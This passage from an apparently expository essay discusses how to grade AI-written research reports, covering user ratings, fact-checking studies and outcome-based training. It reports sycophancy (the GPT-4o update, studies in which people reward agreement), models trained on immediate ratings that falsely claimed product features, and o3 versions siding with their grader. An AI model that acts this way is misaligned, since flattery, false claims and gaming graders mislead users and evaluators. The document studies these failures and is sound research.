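| Edits | The exact passage she wanted to change | Errors she didn't notice, and faults too big to fix by editing |
| Follow-up requests | What she still needed after reading | Whether the report failed or prompted a good new question |
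| Use of the report | Whether she found it worth citing or acting on | Whether acting on it was wise |

Haddad, Bareket and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools*, analysed 258,935 queries to two tools from the Allen Institute for AI, one that finds papers and one that writes a cited report in answer to a scientific question. Users gave a thumbs rating to fewer than 2% of the results. Clicks on links to the papers' pages better predicted whether someone would use the tools again, so Haddad and colleagues treated a click as the main sign of success. But the engineer might click on a study because it looks useful or because she doubts what the report says about it.

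Follow-up requests are a better guide to what context was missing. When the junior researchers in Wen and colleagues' study reworded a request, they usually added something they had left out.

### Facts the requester can't check

*DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people can check reports on their own questions, under conditions that should have favoured the checkers. The researchers recruited PhD-level specialists in fields such as public health and control theory. Each specialist wrote six research questions on subjects in which they had published as first author, received an AI-written report on each, and picked the three they felt most confident checking. A quarter of the claims they checked were hidden tests. A few of these were true, and the rest were sentences from the reports to which the researchers had added an error, such as a misattributed citation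 or an exaggerated finding. The specialists knew about the hidden tests and knew that their full pay depended on passing them.

The specialists judged only 60.8% of the hidden tests correctly. The published test set contains 143 of these claims, 120 of them with a planted error, so someone who rejected everything would have scored 84%. A score of 60.8% means 56 mistakes, so even if the specialists wrongly rejected all 23 true claims, they must have accepted at least 33 false ones.

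The specialists' accuracy rose to 90.9% over three more rounds, in which they compared their verdicts with those of AI fact-checkers and read the AI's evidence. In the first of these rounds, correct AI verdicts led them to fix their mistakes on 22.4% of the hidden tests, while wrong ones misled them on 2.8%. Some of the improvement may have come from looking again, since nobody rechecked the claims without the AI's evidence. Still, requesters seem to judge facts much better when someone shows them the evidence. The engineer resembles these specialists, but the journalist would probably do worse.

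Other errors are easy to spot, but only for a reader who opens the source. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026) found that citations failed to verify 10% to 20% of the claims in AI-written investment reports. One report claimed that the UK's competition regulator had closed an investigation into Amazon in February 2024, but the regulator's page it cited gives the date as 3 November. An investor who finds the report convincing has little reason to click the link.

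### Approval for agreement

A requester may also prefer a report that confirms what she already thinks. Sycophancy is an AI model's tendency to flatter users and agree with them. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model it used in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days.

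User feedback contributed to this failure twice. The update added thumbs ratings as an extra reward in training, and OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check. Before the release, a small group of users also tried the new model and seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and went with the users' verdict. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted focusing too much on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight.

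OpenAI changed several things at once, so we can't tell from its account how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs ratings. Controlled experiments give better evidence that people reward agreement. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people. In one, 800 people told a chatbot about a real conflict from their past and discussed it with the chatbot, which either endorsed or criticised what they had done. Across the experiments, people rated the endorsing answers 9% to 15% higher in quality. They also trusted the endorsing chatbot more, although it left them more convinced that they had been right and less willing to make amends.

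In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues also varied the tone of the answers, and a warmer tone didn't significantly change the quality ratings. People therefore seem to have rewarded the agreement itself. However, the study only compared approval with disapproval, so it doesn't show how people would have rated an impartial answer.

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) had 200 people discuss policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should be standard, with one of four versions of the same model. One version had instructions to put accuracy ahead of agreement, one to be mildly agreeable, and one to be strongly agreeable. The fourth, an ordinary chatbot included for comparison, had no such instructions. In a separate test, where a simulated user kept pushing for wrong answers, the accuracy-first version ended up with the right answer 82% of the time, compared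 with 60% for the ordinary version and 9% for the strongly agreeable one.

Yet people gave the accuracy-first version the lowest ratings for respect and satisfaction. Its satisfaction rating averaged 3.76 out of 5, compared with 4.41 for the ordinary version. The agreeable versions did no better than the ordinary one, which already agreed with users most of the time. Naveed and Fain can't say whether people disliked the disagreement or the way the model expressed it, because the instructions affected both.

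People notice heavy flattery. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), participants found supportive but balanced answers the warmest, and in most conditions they found more flattering answers less warm. Quiet agreement may therefore be a bigger risk in research reports than lavish praise. Warnings may not help much, since the labels tested in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) changed how people saw a chatbot but not how much it influenced them.

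None of these studies used research reports. In a comparable case, an engineer who already favours a strict threshold might read a report that recommends a lenient one on good evidence. If she marks it down, a model trained on her grades could learn to infer what she favours and recommend that, much as later versions of o3 sided with their grader. Evaluators could test for this bias by asking requesters, before they read a report, to write down the conclusion they expect, then checking whether reports that agree with it get higher grades than equally accurate ones that don't.

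### Grading after the outcome

People can mark an answer down for misleading them only once they realise that it did. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used a model to classify more than 500,000 interactions that users of Anthropic's Claude had rated. Thumbs-up ratings were more common than average when users appeared to have adopted a false belief because of the AI, and less common than average when they had acted on its advice, for example by sending a message it had drafted, and often regretted doing so. These cases were rare, and the classification was imperfect.

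Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tried to give graders the benefit of hindsight during training. Their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, shows the grader a simulated outcome of the advice before asking for a verdict. To see why this helps, let $s$ be the true state of the world, $a$ what the user does after getting the advice, and $U(s, a)$ how well that turns out. A simplified version of their argument compares two estimates of the advice's value:

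$$V_{\text{now}} = \sum_s b(s \mid \text{advice})\,U(s, a) \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \sum_s P(s)\,U(s, a)$$

Here $b$ is what the user believes after getting the advice, and $P$ comes from a simulator that isn't given the advice. Advice can raise $V_{\text{now}}$ by making the user too optimistic, but it can raise $V_{\text{hindsight}}$ only if it leads to a better action.

Liang and colleagues tested the method mainly on a chatbot that advised shoppers. Each shopper had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and had to ask about the features of three products, which the chatbot could see. A larger language model played the shopper, decided whether to buy, and chose the better of two consultations. In one version of the training, it chose before learning whether the product met the requirement, and in the other it chose afterwards. The researchers scored the real benefit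 as −1 for an unsuitable purchase, 0 for no purchase, and up to 1 for a suitable one, depending on the price.

When trained on immediate verdicts, one small model reached an average satisfaction rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but the average benefit to shoppers was −0.71. Models trained this way claimed that products had features they lacked. When the model was trained on verdicts given with hindsight, the satisfaction rating was only 0.41, but the benefit rose to 0.18.

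Next, 200 people each shopped with one of two chatbots built on another small model. They rated the chatbot before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement.

| Result | Chatbot trained on immediate verdicts | Chatbot trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
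| Average benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Before they knew the outcome, people rated the misleading chatbot as highly as the more honest one.

### Outcomes that come late or never

A shopper can quickly find out whether a television has 8K resolution, but the engineer's agency might need several winters to see whether its threshold kept out poor heat pumps. Liang and colleagues prove that a hindsight verdict gets closer to the truth the longer the grader waits, but by their formula the improvement can be slow. If each period counts $\gamma$ times as much as the one before it, the part of the outcome still unseen after $N$ periods can account for up to $\gamma^{N+1}$ of the largest possible difference between two reports. With monthly periods and $\gamma = 0.99$, that share is 88% after one year and still 30% after ten.

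Even then, a good outcome doesn't prove that the report was good. A mild winter can make a poor threshold look sensible, and nobody knows what the agency would have decided after reading a different report. If a better system raised the share of decisions that turn out well from 60% to 70%, evaluators would need to follow about 350 decisions per system to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. The journalist only wants to understand the subject, so there may be no decision to follow.

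Simulation avoids the wait, and in the shopping tests even a small, less accurate simulator helped. But those tests had a table of product features that determined whether a purchase was suitable. To simulate the effects of a subsidy threshold, a model would need data on how heat pumps perform in occupied homes at −25 °C, which is what the engineer wanted to find out. If it relied on manufacturers' ratings instead, it would favour a report that made the same mistake. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that complex, multi-stage processes will need other forms of simulation.

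Asking the requester again after a few weeks would be more practical. By then, the agency's lawyers might have rejected one of the studies, or the engineer might have had to redo part of the research herself. Either event would give her information she didn't have when she finished reading, though it wouldn't show whether the threshold was right.

### Who should grade what

Requesters and fact-checkers make different mistakes, so evaluators can assign each group the criteria it judges most accurately. Graders who don't know what the requester needed can check facts, citations and reasoning. The requester, or graders who have her brief, can judge relevance, depth, format and usefulness.

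Some benchmarks already have procedures for the checks that don't need context. Fan and colleagues score how well each cited source supports its claim, from 0 to 2. Han and colleagues also check uncited claims by tracing them to the earlier sentences they depend on. A claim can match its source and still be wrong if the source is outdated or disputed, so the fact-checkers in *DeepFact* also search the wider literature. In *CompareDR* (2026), an LLM judge can request an outside check of a fact if the answer could change the score it gives, but it can't request one for the report's coverage, organisation or recommendations.

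Suppose a heat-pump report recommends a minimum coefficient of performance of 2.0 at −20 °C because pumps in 40 occupied homes averaged 2.1. The table shows what each grader might find.

| Criterion | Grader | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Citation support | Fact-checker | The cited study gives 2.1 as the laboratory rating and 1.7 as the average in the homes |
| Factual accuracy | Heat-pump specialist | Two other field studies also found averages below 2.0 |
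| Reasoning | Any careful grader | An average of 1.7 doesn't support the claim that typical pumps would pass |
| Relevance | Engineer | The comparison of thresholds is what she needs, but the history of heat pumps isn't |
| Depth | Engineer | The report explains terms she knows and gives too few results below −15 °C |
| Format | Engineer | She wants the results in a table sorted by temperature |
| Usefulness | Engineer | She can use the comparison once someone corrects the figures, but not the recommendation |

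If the engineer had graded the report alone, she might have approved the recommendation, because the report presented the 2.1 as the kind of field measurement she trusts. The fact-checker would have caught the error but couldn't have known that she didn't need the history.

If the journalist had requested the same report, the findings on citations, facts and reasoning would still hold, and only the engineer's verdicts would need replacing. Evaluators can therefore do the slow checks once and reuse the results for other requesters.

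The engineer should see the fact-checkers' findings before she gives her final verdict on usefulness. If she also gives a verdict beforehand, comparing the two would show how much of her approval depended on false claims. Evaluators should keep the scores separate, because averaging them could let a convenient table offset a wrong efficiency figure.

### Where accuracy depends on purpose

A grader can't answer some questions about accuracy without knowing what the report is for. Suppose another study measured an average of 1.7 in only 12 homes, with individual results from 1.3 to 2.2. A fact-checker can confirm these numbers but can't say whether they are strong enough evidence. They may be enough for the journalist to write that the pumps in one small study used less electricity than ordinary electric heaters would have, but they are too weak for a subsidy rule that a manufacturer might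 challenge in court. The fact-checker should report the number of homes and the spread of results, and let the engineer decide whether they are enough for her.

Omissions are harder to divide this way. A report could quote every figure correctly but leave out that the study didn't count the electricity used by backup heaters, which switch on in the coldest hours. The engineer might not know this information exists, and a fact-checker who checks each claim in the report won't come across it. A specialist could list what the report left out, and the engineer could mark what would change her decision, but the list could run to dozens of items, and choosing the most important ones requires some idea of the report's purpose. Identifying omissions therefore suits a specialist who has read the engineer's brief.

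Simplifications cause a similar problem. Some of the errors that Huang and colleagues planted in the *DeepFact* reports are neglected qualifiers. "Heat pumps work at −25 °C" would mislead the engineer unless the report said which models do and how efficiently. The same sentence could be a fair summary in the journalist's explainer, provided the article doesn't suggest that heat pumps work as well in such cold as in mild weather. A fact-checker who doesn't know who the reader is has to hold both reports to the same standard.

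Even checking simple facts requires some context, because someone has to choose which facts to check. Huang and colleagues note that one claim can take hours to verify and a report can contain hundreds, so their specialists checked only a sample, chosen for importance and risk. A fact-checker who doesn't know about the subsidy might spend a day on sales figures and never open the field study. The engineer could prevent this by marking the conclusions she plans to rely on, without explaining why they matter.
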